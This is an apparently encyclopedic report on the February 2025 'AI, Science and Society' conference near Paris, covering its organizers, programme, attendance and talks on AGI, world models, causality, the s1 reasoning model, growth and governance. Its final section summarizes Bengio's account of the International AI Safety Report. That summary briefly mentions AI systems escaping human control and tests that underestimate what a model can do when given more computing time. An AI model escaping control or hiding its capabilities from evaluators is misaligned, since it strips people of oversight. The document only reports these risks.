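# The AI, Science and Society Conference, Paris, February 2025

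## How the conference came about and who organized it

"AI, Science and Society" was a scientific conference on artificial intelligence (AI) held on 6 and 7 February 2025 in Palaiseau, just outside Paris. Institut Polytechnique de Paris (IP Paris), a group of six engineering schools, organized it on the campus of École Polytechnique, the best known of the six. Several thousand people came to hear researchers from universities and companies such as Meta and Google DeepMind discuss how AI works, how it is affecting the sciences, and how it may affect the economy and society. The organizers also called the event the Science Days.

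The conference was the first event of AI Action Week, the French government's programme around the AI Action Summit. France and India co-chaired the summit, which brought governments, companies and civil society to the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), it built on earlier summits at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024.

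### IP Paris, Hi! PARIS and the AI Clusters

IP Paris was founded in 2019, two years after President Emmanuel Macron announced the plan for it. It comprises six schools: École Polytechnique, which dates from 1794, ENSTA, the École nationale des ponts et chaussées, ENSAE Paris, Télécom Paris and Télécom SudParis. The merger was still unfinished in 2025. Thierry Coulhon, the president of IP Paris, told France 24 during the summit that "we are trying to turn them into a single institution". École Polytechnique still had its own president, Laura Chaubard, who gave one of the opening speeches.

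In September 2020, IP Paris and the business school HEC Paris set up Hi! PARIS, a joint centre for AI and data science. Its five founding corporate sponsors were L'Oréal, Capgemini, Total, Kering and Rexel (Hi! PARIS, 2020). Schneider Electric and Vinci had joined them by January 2025, according to IP Paris' press release for the conference, *Conférence internationale « IA, Science and Society »* (2025).

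Public money came later, through the AI Clusters, university centres of AI research and training funded from the government's investment plan France 2030. The government opened the competition for them in June 2023. ANR's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt IA Cluster*, the report of the national research agency that ran the competition, records that twelve centres submitted full applications. An international panel led by Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Antoine Bordes of the company Helsing recommended nine of them. While the panel was still working, the state cut the budget from €500 million to €360 million and shortened the projects from seven years to five.

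Macron announced the nine winners on 21 May 2024. Hi! PARIS was by then a larger consortium that included the national research bodies CNRS and Inria and the University of Technology of Troyes. It received €70 million, the same as Grenoble, while Université Paris Sciences et Lettres (PSL) received €75 million, according to the French government's *L’IA comme un accelerateur et un differentiateur d’innovation* (2024).

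Coulhon has described the award as €70 million over seven years, but IP Paris (2024) gave the period as five years when the result came out. He was probably remembering the original terms. He also said that seven companies had contributed €1 million a year for five years so that Hi! PARIS could enter the competition. If he meant €1 million from each, the total was €35 million.

### A suggestion from the Élysée

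The story of how IP Paris came to hold the conference comes from Coulhon himself. He told it in News Tank Éducation & Recherche's *IA : « Conséquences incroyables sur l’économie, la société, l’humanité »* (2025), an interview that the French education news service published on the morning of 7 February. (He speaks in it of what the researchers will say "tomorrow, the day after", so he may have given it a little earlier.)

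Coulhon said that the Élysée (the president's office) and the summit's general secretariat had suggested that IP Paris host the event. IP Paris had no control over the summit's dates, but it was already thinking about an event to launch its AI Cluster, so the proposal suited it perfectly. The timing is plausible, since according to ANR the prime minister signed the formal decision on the clusters only on 4 November 2024, three months before the conference, and Sorbonne Université planned to launch its own cluster in April 2025. Coulhon said openly that he wanted both to promote Hi! PARIS and to lead what he called the "équipe France" of AI.

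Coulhon, a mathematician by training, had worked at the Élysée from June 2017 to October 2020 as Macron's adviser on education, higher education, research and innovation. He was there when the government launched its first AI plan in 2018. His time there may have been why the suggestion came to him, though he did not say so. A more ordinary explanation is that IP Paris led one of the three best-funded clusters in the country and had to organize a launch anyway.

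The conference was first called "Science for AI, AI for Science", without the word "society". Coulhon explained that the first half referred to the scientific foundations of AI and the second to the effects of AI on the sciences. To illustrate the second, he recalled a visit by two ministers, Philippe Baptiste (research) and Clara Chappaz (AI), to three biology laboratories. He said their projects had little in common except that they all relied heavily on AI. CNRS has a centre with almost the same name, "AI for Science and Science for AI", and noted at the time that the centre's director, Jalal Fadili, sat on the conference's scientific committee. Coulhon did not say whether the conference title came from the centre.

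He and his colleagues soon found this framing too narrow and widened it to include AI's impact on society "while keeping a scientific perspective". His examples were the economist Philippe Aghion on AI and the economy and the political theorist Danielle Allen on work. He argued that such talks were still science, not politics, and that the conference would stay out of the summit's geopolitical discussions. A month earlier, he had called the conference "a key pillar" of the summit in his invitation letter, which appeared on 8 January as ENSAE Paris' *Inscrivez-vous pour participer à la conférence "AI, SCIENCE AND SOCIETY" !* (2025). Both descriptions can be true, but they would have given researchers deciding whether to attend quite different expectations.

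Michael Jordan, the general chair, had his own reasons for including society in the conference. GWU Competition Lab's *AI, Science and Society*, an announcement from George Washington University, reproduces his statement in full. He argues that describing AI as "human-like" oversimplifies intelligence, which is social as well as cognitive and arises from interactions among individuals, communities and institutions. Physicists and biologists already study phenomena that emerge when many different entities interact, and economists design mechanisms and institutions that must keep working in a changing environment. Jordan wanted these fields to inform how people build, use and govern AI, so that it strengthens collective intelligence rather than replacing human intelligence.

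This is a bigger change than the one Coulhon described. Coulhon sees society mainly as something that AI affects, with social scientists measuring the effects, while Jordan also sees economics and the social sciences as a source of ideas for the technology itself. The subtitle, "Connections, Collectives, and Collaboration", looks much closer to Jordan's idea than to Coulhon's.

### The chairs, the committee and the staff

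Jordan is a professor of computer science and statistics at Berkeley and holds a position at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. The local chair was Eric Moulines, a professor at École Polytechnique. ActuIA's *Eric Moulines* lists his fields as statistical learning and signal processing. The conference was meant to launch the Hi! PARIS centre's cluster, which Moulines ran. Jordan sat on the centre's Scientific Advisory Board, according to HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*.

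The two chairs belonged to a scientific committee of ten. On the conference website, IP Paris' *AI, Science and Society*, the members appear with their institutions and, for seven of them, an AI Cluster:

| AI Cluster | Committee members and their institutions |
|---|---|
| PR[AI]RIE-PSAI | Isabelle Ryl (PSL); Jamal Atif (Paris Dauphine, part of PSL); Michael Jordan (Berkeley and Inria) |
| DATAIA | Alexandra Bensamoun (Université Paris-Saclay); Cedric Auliac (CEA) |
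| Hi! PARIS | Eric Moulines (École Polytechnique) |
| MIAI | Karteek Alahari (Inria Grenoble) |
| None given | Constance De Leusse (École normale supérieure, part of PSL); Stéphane Canu (INSA Rouen); Jalal Fadili (CNRS and Ensicaen) |

The list does not give the members' disciplines, so it is unclear how many of the ten came from the social sciences, which the new title had brought in. A few members' other jobs are on record. Ryl led the PSL cluster, PR[AI]RIE-PSAI. An undated programme from PEPR IA, the national AI research programme, lists Canu as deputy to the scientific director at the DGRI, the research ministry's directorate for research and innovation, though he may not have held that post in February 2025.

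Coulhon was proud of this committee. He told News Tank Éducation & Recherche that he had been prepared for some resentment among French institutions when IP Paris got the event, so he tried to open it to everyone straight away. He said the committee united CNRS, the atomic and alternative energy commission CEA, Inria, the AI Clusters, Université Paris-Saclay and the other AI centres, and that in the end everybody felt welcome and took part.

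This is correct for the national research bodies and Paris-Saclay, as the table shows, but overstated for the clusters. The committee's members came from only four of the nine clusters, with three from PR[AI]RIE-PSAI. The clusters of Sorbonne Université, Lorraine, Toulouse, Côte d'Azur and Rennes had no named member. The four represented were the three best-funded clusters and DATAIA, the Paris-Saclay cluster, which together held €235 million of the €360 million that the state had awarded. Although the conference was international, nearly all the committee members worked in France, most of them in or around Paris. Jordan was the only one listed with a post abroad.

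Counting names slightly understates the clusters' connections to the committee, though, because CNRS and Inria belong to several clusters. AEF info's *Clusters IA* lists both as partners in the Sorbonne, Lorraine and Côte d'Azur consortia, so those three had at least an indirect connection. According to the same lists, Toulouse and Rennes lacked even an indirect connection.

Coulhon's other claim, that everyone took part, has better support. The Sorbonne's AI centre, SCAI (2025), reported that it had presented several projects at the conference, including one on AI and democracy and another on clinical trials for cancers with a poor prognosis. 3IA Côte d'Azur's *AI Action Summit 2025* (2025) announced that the institute's scientific director, Nicholas Ayache, would speak in the symposium on health. After the conference, IP Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit*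 (2025) credited a commitment by "IP Paris and all AI Clusters". The other clusters were therefore welcome to take part, but five of them had no visible role in deciding the scientific programme.

IP Paris made the committee responsible for the science, but the website has no information on how the members chose speakers, whether they issued an open call, or how much the two chairs had settled beforehand. Jordan and Moulines probably invited speakers personally, since the programme had so many famous names, but this is a guess.

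The team that did the practical work was small for a conference at which Coulhon expected more than 4,000 people. Christine Nayagam was chief organizer, Isidora Charles ran operations, Chandrew Camalacannane handled art direction and social media, and Bruno Bouvet looked after the website. Nayagam also coordinated a working group of 21 doctoral students.

### Who paid, and who gets the credit

IP Paris said in its announcement, *AI Action Summit Conference*, that its AI Cluster, whose full name is Hi! PARIS Cluster 2030, supported the conference. It did not describe the support. Neither the announcement nor the press release gives a budget or shows how the costs were divided among IP Paris, the cluster's public grant, the companies and the summit's organizers.

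In a general description of itself in the press release, IP Paris named the seven companies as patrons of its AI centre, Hi! PARIS, not as sponsors of the conference. If Hi! PARIS paid some of the conference's costs, the companies may have contributed indirectly, as may taxpayers through France 2030, but IP Paris does not say so in the release.

The institutions involved gave different accounts of who organized the conference. IP Paris called itself the organizer and École Polytechnique the venue. École Polytechnique (2025) described the same roles, although its headline credited the school with opening the Paris summit. HEC Paris wrote that Hi! PARIS had organized the event. HEC is not one of the six schools of IP Paris, but it co-founded Hi! PARIS, so this account gave it a share in the conference that the others did not. Inria Chile's *The AI Action Summit kicks off in Paris* (2025) reported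 that Inria had "co-organized" the days with IP Paris and that Jordan, whose French post is at Inria, had coordinated them.

These accounts of who organized the conference don't necessarily conflict, because the institutions overlap so much that one person could represent most of them. Moulines taught at École Polytechnique, which belongs to IP Paris, and he ran the Hi! PARIS cluster, in which HEC and Inria are partners. Each of these institutions chose a description that included itself. Sorbonne Université, which belonged to neither IP Paris nor Hi! PARIS, named IP Paris as the organizer.

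## The programme, the format and the audience

The conference ran from about nine in the morning until seven in the evening on both days. For one half-day block on each day the audience split up among four parallel symposia, and the rest of the time everyone could follow the same talks and discussions. IP Paris published this timetable on the conference's home page:

| Day and time | Format | Speakers or titles |
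|---|---|---|
| 6 February, 9:15 | Inauguration | |
| 9:35 | Plenaries | Eric Xing, Emmanuel Candès, Asuman Özdağlar |
| 11:50 | Roundtable | AI at an Inflection Point: Where Do Foundation Models Lead Us? |
| 14:00 | Symposia | Frontiers in Generative AI; Foundation models: From theory to practice; Large Language Models: past, present, future; The road to trustworthy AI |
| 17:00 | Plenaries | Bernhard Schölkopf, Yann LeCun |
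| 18:10 | Fireside chat | Michael Jordan, Yann LeCun, Bernhard Schölkopf, Stéphane Mallat |
| 7 February, 9:15 | Symposia | AI for a sustainable future; The mathematics of machine learning; AI for health; AI and Education |
| 14:00 | Plenaries | Michael Jordan, Yoshua Bengio, Danielle Allen, Erik Brynjolfsson, Philippe Aghion |
| 17:50 | Roundtable | From building AI to living in a world built on AI |
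| 18:30 | Closing speech | |

Most of the ten plenary speakers worked on the technology itself. Xing came from Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI and Carnegie Mellon, Candès from Stanford, Özdağlar from MIT, Schölkopf from the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen and Bengio from the University of Montreal. LeCun had posts at Meta and at the Courant Institute in New York. The social scientists were Allen, Aghion and the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson, all scheduled for the last afternoon. The programme therefore started with the foundations of AI and added society at the end, much as the conference's title had over time.

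The organizers seem to have changed the timetable after publishing it. Ana-Paula Correia's *AI, Science, and Society* (2025) is a blog post by a viewer in North America who followed the first day on YouTube. Correia lists a keynote by Jordan on that day instead of the second, and places the mathematics of machine learning among the first day's symposia. She also adds Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind to the morning's speakers, though Barral may only have sat on the roundtable. *Scientists’ conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* (2025), a report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, also quotes Jordan speaking on the Thursday, but he was already due at the fireside chat that evening, so the quotation doesn't confirm that his keynote was moved.

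### What the formats were for

IP Paris promised keynote lectures by internationally known experts, panel discussions on new trends and ethical questions, and sessions to present collaborative research. The timetable listed these as plenaries, roundtables and symposia. The fireside chat was a conversation among four researchers, two of whom had just given plenary talks. According to ELLIS (2025), a European network of AI researchers, they discussed social intelligence, sustainable AI, ethics and regulation, and the future of the field.

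Three of the four symposia on the first afternoon covered the closely related subjects of generative AI, foundation models and large language models. Generative AI produces text, images or other material. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, and large language models are the foundation models that work with text. Someone interested in the technology behind ChatGPT could reasonably have gone to any of the three.

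Karteek Alahari, a member of the scientific committee, chaired the symposium on generative AI. ELLIS reported that Mallat and Daniel Cremers took part and that the session explored the mathematical foundations of generative AI. Vicky Kalogeiton, a professor at École Polytechnique, presented a specific application, her group's work on turning news reports, stories and speech into videos that convey the emotions in the original. The group borrows from filmmakers, who choose camera angles, lighting and cuts to produce a feeling in the viewer, according to École Polytechnique's *AI summit* (2025). Part of the work is getting a model to analyse how the characters in a film interact, using text, images, sound and video together.

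The second morning focused more on uses of AI. 3IA Côte d'Azur announced six speakers for the health symposium, including the geneticist Edith Heard, who headed the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, and Alison Noble, a biomedical engineer at Oxford. They were to discuss how AI could use data from medical imaging, genomics, electronic health records and wearable devices to detect disease, predict patients' outcomes and help develop drugs.

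The sustainability symposium covered the use of AI to reach the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2030. It also covered the environmental impact of AI itself and how more efficient algorithms and infrastructure could reduce it. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *AI Action Summit Conference* named four moderators: Thomas Le Goff of Télécom Paris, Alexandre d'Aspremont of the École normale supérieure, Ricardo Vinuesa of KTH in Stockholm and Lynn Kaack of the Hertie School in Berlin. The conference's home page also listed Vinuesa and Kaack among the speakers, so some of the four probably gave talks as well.

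### One symposium in detail: trustworthy AI

The symposium on trustworthy AI has the fullest published account, in École Polytechnique's *AI Summit* (2025). Florence d'Alché-Buc, a professor at Télécom Paris, moderated the symposium, which had five speakers and at most three hours before the evening plenaries.

Jean-Michel Loubes, a research director at Inria, talked about bias, meaning errors that consistently go in one direction. His example was an algorithm that recommends jobs on the basis of short biographies. When he changed only the pronouns in a biography from masculine to feminine, the recommendation changed from surgeon to nurse. This test does not show where the bias comes from, which may be the training data or the algorithm itself.

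Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explained that a prediction can change the thing it predicts, a problem that would remain even with unbiased data. YouTube estimates how long a user will watch each video and puts the most promising one at the top. Users tend to click on the top video, so the estimate comes true partly because YouTube acted on it. Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. If a navigation app forecasts light traffic on a quiet road and sends enough drivers down it, the road fills up. This makes it harder to check a system by comparing its predictions with what happened. The YouTube model would look accurate and the navigation app inaccurate, for reasons that have little to do with how well either modelled its users.

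Michael Krajecki, research director of AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency, discussed the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act classes some applications as risky, including systems that recommend job candidates, which are similar to Loubes' example. Designers of such a system must prove that it complies with the law, and a company that buys and uses it is also accountable.

Aymeric Dieuleveut, a professor at École Polytechnique, spoke about privacy, particularly federated learning, a way to train a model on people's data without collecting it in one place. In the standard version, a central server sends the current model to many devices. Each device improves the model a little using its own data and sends back only the changes, which the server averages into a new model. Phones already use this to suggest the next word in a text message. Dieuleveut's team works on decentralized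 versions, and he discussed how they could withstand a participant who disrupts the learning process. Federated learning is vulnerable to such disruption because keeping the data private prevents anyone from inspecting the data behind an update.

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, asked who decides how AI should be trusted and who is supposed to trust it. She thought the answers depended on the social and political setting, and pointed to the United Nations' advisory body on AI as an attempt at a worldwide discussion. Loubes, Hardt and Dieuleveut had described problems on which mathematicians can make progress. Hall's question is hard to fit with the rest of the session because better mathematics would not settle who ought to decide.

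École Polytechnique reported that the speakers wanted support for independent academic research and more work across mathematics, computer science and the social sciences. It reported no disagreement among them, either because they agreed on much or because the school, which was summarizing an event on its own campus, left the disagreements out.

### Posters and the broadcast

Researchers presented posters outside the lecture theatres. Coulhon described this part of the programme as a place for young doctoral students, but 3IA Côte d'Azur also announced posters by Fabien Gandon, Marco Lorenzi and Pierre Alliez, who all held research chairs at the institute.

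One poster, "Improved Stability and Generalization Guarantees of the Decentralized SGD Algorithm", was closely related to Dieuleveut's talk. Batiste Le Bars of Inria was to present it, according to Cédric Gouy-Pailler's announcement for the REDEEM research project, *Join us at AI Action Summit 6-7/02/2025 at Ecole Polytechnique*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard method for training AI models. It repeatedly takes a small random sample of the data and adjusts the model slightly to reduce its errors on that sample. The decentralized form has no central server. Each machine takes these steps on its own data and regularly averages its model with those of its neighbours in a network.

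Generalization is how well a trained model does on data it has never seen. Earlier work had claimed that decentralized training generalizes worse than centralized training, but Le Bars showed that decentralized SGD can match it. This is a mathematical guarantee of interest mainly to specialists, and it shows how technical the conference's posters could be.

The AI Clusters may also have been most visible through the posters. In Inria Chile's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), Fabien Le Voyer, who directed Inria's AI programme, said that Inria would highlight all nine clusters at the conference, but did not say how. SCAI, the Sorbonne centre, presented projects there but also did not specify the format. One of them, Renaissance, is a collaboration with the art collective Obvious to build open-source systems that generate high-quality video from text.

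People who could not come to Palaiseau could watch a live broadcast on IP Paris' YouTube channel. Afterwards, IP Paris posted one link to the recordings for each day. If each link led to a single continuous video, online viewers would have had access to only some of the parallel symposia. IP Paris did not publish the number of online viewers with its attendance figures.

### Counting participants, speakers and sessions

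Coulhon gave his figures to News Tank Éducation & Recherche before or during the conference. IP Paris published its own on 10 February, three days after the end. They differ from each other and from the timetable:

| | Coulhon | Home page | IP Paris afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | more than 4,000 expected | | more than 3,800 |
| Speakers | about 30 | 20 named | 94 |
| Plenary sessions | | 10 talks, 2 roundtables, 1 fireside chat | 12 |
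| Keynotes | | 10 plenary talks | 9 |
| Symposia | | 8 | 7 |
| Roundtables | | 2 | 9 |

The two speaker counts, about thirty and 94, probably differ because they cover different sessions. Coulhon said there would be about thirty speakers "in all", but he was talking about plenaries and roundtables. The trustworthy AI symposium had six people on stage, including the moderator, and the health symposium also had six. Seven symposia of that size would add 42 people, for a total of 72. Larger symposia, and the ministers and officials who gave speeches, could account for most of the other 22.

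The counts of the symposia are harder to reconcile. IP Paris counted seven, but the home page listed eight, and ELLIS named a ninth, "AI Impact in Sciences and Humanities", with Iryna Gurevych, Jean Ponce and Justine Cassell. Sources other than the home page describe that symposium and five others, on generative AI, trustworthy AI, mathematics, health and sustainability. If IP Paris's count is right, the seventh would be one of the remaining three, on foundation models, large language models and education.

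The organizers may have merged the two sessions on foundation models and language models, which overlapped, and replaced the education symposium with the one on sciences and humanities. This fits Coulhon's interview, in which he named the sciences and humanities among the main themes and said that education would be less prominent in the plenaries and roundtables, though speakers would still address it. No source confirms either change.

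If each of the seven symposia included a panel discussion, those panels and the two roundtables on the timetable would make nine. The missing keynote may be Bengio's. ELLIS described his session as a plenary and roundtable with Nuria Oliver, director of the network's unit in Alicante, so IP Paris may not have counted it as a keynote, but counting it as a roundtable would bring that total to ten. The count of twelve plenary sessions matches the ten talks and two roundtables on the home page only if the fireside chat is excluded. These totals cannot be checked without a final programme.

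The 3,800 participants were probably in Palaiseau in person. IP Paris wrote that they "attended the discussions and presentations", and a year later, in *AI in Paris* (2026), that the conference had "brought together" the same number. Coulhon had also closed registration, which suggests that seats were running out and that the number didn't include people watching on YouTube.

What IP Paris counted is less clear. If Coulhon's figure of just over 4,000 was for registrations, a turnout of 3,800 would be about 95%, which would be remarkable for a two-day event outside the city. Either registrations went well beyond 4,000 or the 3,800 figure is also based on registrations. IP Paris also did not say whether it counted people who came on both days once or twice, or whether it included speakers and staff. The other reports are too vague to help. École Polytechnique (2025) wrote of "several thousand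 participants", and Dawn mentioned a "packed lecture theatre" at the opening without giving its size.

### The audience

Coulhon expected an audience well informed about science and economics, but this was not an official requirement. GWU Competition Lab listed admission as "Open to everyone", and people registered online. The programme must still have narrowed the audience, since many of the talks were technical and at least the sustainability symposium was in English only.

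According to IP Paris, the participants included researchers, teachers, students, companies and entrepreneurs. The United Nations, the OECD (the organization of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy) and France's national AI commission sent people, as did several ministries and French and foreign embassies. SCAI mentioned decision-makers, industrialists and renowned experts but not students, though many students may have attended. Coulhon put the number of students at IP Paris at 10,000, so even a modest turnout from its schools would have filled a large part of the seats.

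IP Paris described the audience only in general terms and gave no breakdown by country, sector or gender, so it is impossible to say whether the audience was mainly French or mainly academic, or how many of the company participants were researchers.

Only the twenty best-known speakers, those listed on the home page, can be counted by gender and affiliation. Seven were women, including two of the ten plenary speakers, Allen and Özdağlar. Four held posts at companies (Meta, IBM, Google DeepMind and InstaDeep), and another four, Aghion, Jordan, Mallat and Francis Bach, held posts at French universities or research institutes.

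## What speakers said about AI's prospects and risks

Few of the people who wrote about the talks were neutral. IP Paris and HEC Paris each regarded the conference as their own event and chose a few quotations to present it. Neither mentioned Yoshua Bengio's plenary on AI safety. The news agency AFP, whose report appeared in Dawn, quoted Jordan but none of the other researchers. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, described several talks in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* (2025), but he had contributed to the report Bengio presented.

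The longest account is by Alfonso Mateos Vicente, a master's student at École Polytechnique, and is available in a Chinese repost, 科技世代千高原's *人工智能行动峰会巴黎理工分会场*. He covered most of the plenaries, but his attributions are not always reliable. For example, he says both LeCun and Schölkopf compared language models to a Scrabble champion who memorized the words without understanding them. Both may have done so, or he may have mixed up his notes.

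### Jordan on AGI and markets

In late 2024, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, wrote that AGI could come within years. Amodei thought it possible as early as 2026. Jordan called this a "Silicon Valley Fever Dream". According to HEC Paris, he objected to companies taking humanity's knowledge for free and spending fortunes to turn it into a single super-intelligence.

He mainly argued that no such system could know enough. What a person wants depends on their situation, the people they deal with and what happens tomorrow, and they may not want a machine to know it. This is close to the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning, that the knowledge a planner would need is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing.

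Jordan wanted AI researchers to learn from markets, which coordinate people without anyone having to know everything. He suggested a new discipline combining computer science, statistics and economics, and said that regulators should look at a system's equilibria, not its algorithms. An equilibrium is a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. In his keynote, he gave the example of privacy, which people will partly give up for a service they value. A rule about the algorithm could fail if companies and users respond by changing what they offer and accept, so the regulator has to predict the resulting equilibrium. McDermid liked the talk but thought that real trade-offs involve more than two parties, and that the new discipline would also need safety engineering, sociology and ethics.

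The argument about knowledge works better against an all-knowing planner than against AGI in general, because a very capable assistant could ask people what they want. According to Mateos Vicente, Jordan himself said in the fireside chat that he wanted an assistant that did things for him. Such an assistant would need to know a good deal about his situation to be useful.

### LeCun and Schölkopf on what language models lack

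Large language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. LeCun said that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence. He pointed out that a four-year-old has already taken in more data through the eyes than the largest language models get from text.

According to figures from HEC Paris, a child receives about twice as much data through the optic nerves in four years as Meta used to train its Llama 3 models. The optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying about one byte a second, which comes to about 115 terabytes over 16,000 waking hours. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 60 terabytes at four bytes each.

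The factor of two does not deserve much weight, because most of what the eye sends in one second is nearly the same as in the second before, and children born blind also learn to talk and reason. LeCun's point about content is more convincing. Babies learn how objects move and fall by watching and touching them, and people seldom write such things down.

He also argued that language models are more likely to go wrong the longer their answers are. If each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer off course, and the model never recovers, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that chance is 37% for a thousand tokens and under 1% for five thousand. The assumption that the model never recovers is the weak point of this argument.

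LeCun's alternative was the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). One part of the system turns the current input, such as a few seconds of video, into a compact internal description. Another part does the same for what comes next. The system learns to predict the second description from the first, without predicting every pixel. In a video of a road, it could track the cars and ignore the exact movement of the leaves, which nobody can predict. LeCun hoped such a model of the world would let machines plan. He told students who wanted to build human-level AI not to work on language models. HEC Paris noted that Meta, his employer, was betting on smart glasses, so he had a commercial reason to favour learning from vision.

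Schölkopf thought the missing ingredient was causality. A model trained on observations learns which things occur together, but not what would happen if someone intervened. For instance, towns at higher altitudes tend to be colder, but heating a town would not lower its altitude. Schölkopf's principle of independent causal mechanisms is that the world consists of separate processes, and that changing one leaves the others unchanged. A model that represented those processes separately could reuse most of its knowledge when one of them changed.

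He illustrated this with the search for planets around other stars. A planet that passes in front of its star dims it slightly, but faults in the telescope can look much the same. Schölkopf modelled the telescope's effect and subtracted it. Distant stars cannot influence one another, so when their measured brightness varies together, the telescope is probably the cause.

### A reasoning model with 1,000 examples

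IP Paris reported that Emmanuel Candès unveiled a mathematical reasoning model that rivalled traditional approaches with 1,000 times less training data. It did not name the model, but the best match is s1, which Candès and his co-authors described a few days before the conference in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025).

The team took an existing language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and trained it further on 1,000 difficult questions with worked solutions written by Google's Gemini model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. They then controlled how long the model reasoned before it answered. If it was about to stop early, they blocked the stop signal and added the word "Wait", and the model often went back and found a mistake. When asked how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry", it first counted two, but it counted three after "Wait" was added.

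These are some of the scores that Muennighoff and colleagues reported, in per cent:

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model | not given | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek's r1-distill | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
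| OpenAI's o1-preview | not given | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

If Candès was talking about s1, he either rounded the 800-fold difference from DeepSeek's model up to "1,000 times" or confused that difference with the number of examples. DeepSeek's model also did better on all three tests, by a wide margin on AIME.

The comparison covers only the last stage of training, and the starting model had already learned from an enormous amount of text. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 worked solutions were correct, which suggests the examples mainly taught the model to reason at length. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which builds on s1, describes the reasoning ability as already latent in the original model. The result is impressive, but it doesn't mean anyone can build a reasoning model from scratch with a thousandth of the data.

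The "raspberry" example also bears on LeCun's argument about errors, because it shows a language model going wrong and then recovering, which his formula rules out. Blocking the stop signal doesn't always work, though. When the researchers did it too often, the model could get stuck in a loop.

### Growth, energy and democratic control

Erik Brynjolfsson drew his evidence on growth from call centres, where workers with an AI assistant resolved queries faster. Mateos Vicente reported that the weakest workers improved the most and the best hardly at all, whereas earlier technology had tended to help skilled workers. Yet productivity growth across the economy had fallen from 2.6% in 2005 to about 1.2%.

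Brynjolfsson gave two explanations for the gap. GDP leaves out much of the value of free services such as YouTube. New technology also tends to follow a "productivity J-curve", in which firms pay for retraining and reorganization first and see the gains later. He cited forecasts of 1.4% to 3.0% productivity growth a year, based partly on Hulten's theorem. The theorem estimates the economy-wide gain by multiplying the saving in each activity by that activity's share of the economy. If AI made tasks worth 10% of the economy 20% cheaper, the total gain would be about 2%. That gain would occur only once, so the annual figure depends heavily on how fast firms adopt the technology.

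Philippe Aghion was more optimistic, according to IP Paris, because AI can also speed up the discovery of new materials and products, which could raise growth year after year. In Mateos Vicente's account, Aghion sounded much more worried. He warned that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia dominated cloud computing and AI chips and could shut out new competitors, and he called for a strong competition policy. The two accounts are consistent if Aghion thought that AI would bring growth only where new firms could enter the market, a condition that IP Paris did not report.

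The speakers also disagreed about energy. David Cox of IBM warned that by 2035 or 2040 computing could need more energy than the world produces, and Schölkopf wanted more work on smaller models. LeCun replied in the fireside chat that people exaggerated the problem, since companies have a strong incentive to make their chips and algorithms more efficient. More efficient systems use less energy per answer, but total energy use can still rise if people ask for many more answers.

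Danielle Allen spoke about who should decide what AI is for. She rejected leaving that decision to technical experts or the market, and said the debate had to go beyond safety to whether AI serves citizens and strengthens democracy. In the closing roundtable, according to Mateos Vicente, she argued against waiting for things to go wrong before choosing a direction. She wanted more public investment and less concentrated power, and compared AGI to the moon, which belongs to everyone. Her paper *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, which she presented at a Harvard Ash Center workshop, links these ideas to what she calls power-sharing liberalism.

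Jordan took nearly the opposite view on timing, saying in the fireside chat that regulating too early just made things harder. Stéphane Mallat answered that everything gets regulated eventually, and that without rules a few monopolies could decide society's future. I find Allen and Mallat more persuasive where a mistake would be hard to reverse, and Jordan more persuasive otherwise, but none of them seems to have made that distinction.

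### Bengio and the International AI Safety Report

Bengio's plenary was about the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. Governments announced the project at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. It was modelled on the UN's climate panel and involved 96 experts, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated experts. The British government provided the secretariat and published the report on 29 January 2025, a week before the conference.

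Bengio divided the risks into three groups. Malicious use includes deepfakes, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from biased decisions to systems that escape human control. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs and lost privacy, come from wide use of AI even when each system works as intended.

He also discussed inference scaling, which means giving a model more computing time for each answer, as the s1 team did with "Wait". Mateos Vicente reported a warning that this could amplify errors and energy use. Inference scaling also makes safety testing harder, because a model that passes a test may be able to do more when it runs for longer. McDermid wrote that the pace of change worried Bengio most, and that there had been significant progress even since the report was finished in late 2024.

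Nuria Oliver, who had worked on the report, joined Bengio for the roundtable. ELLIS recorded only that the session highlighted the findings. McDermid listed the concerns raised: AI systems that act on their own, language models' lack of "self-awareness", cybersecurity and the concentration of power in a few organizations. He said that people generally agreed on the need for policy as well as engineering, and that good regulation could help innovation.

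Bengio had been blunter the day before at the École normale supérieure in Paris. AFP reported that he was terrified that humanity "could disappear within 10 years" (*International report warns against loss of control over AI*, The Sun, Malaysia). He didn't see how the world would get through this without government intervention. This was his own view, as the international report makes no policy recommendations.

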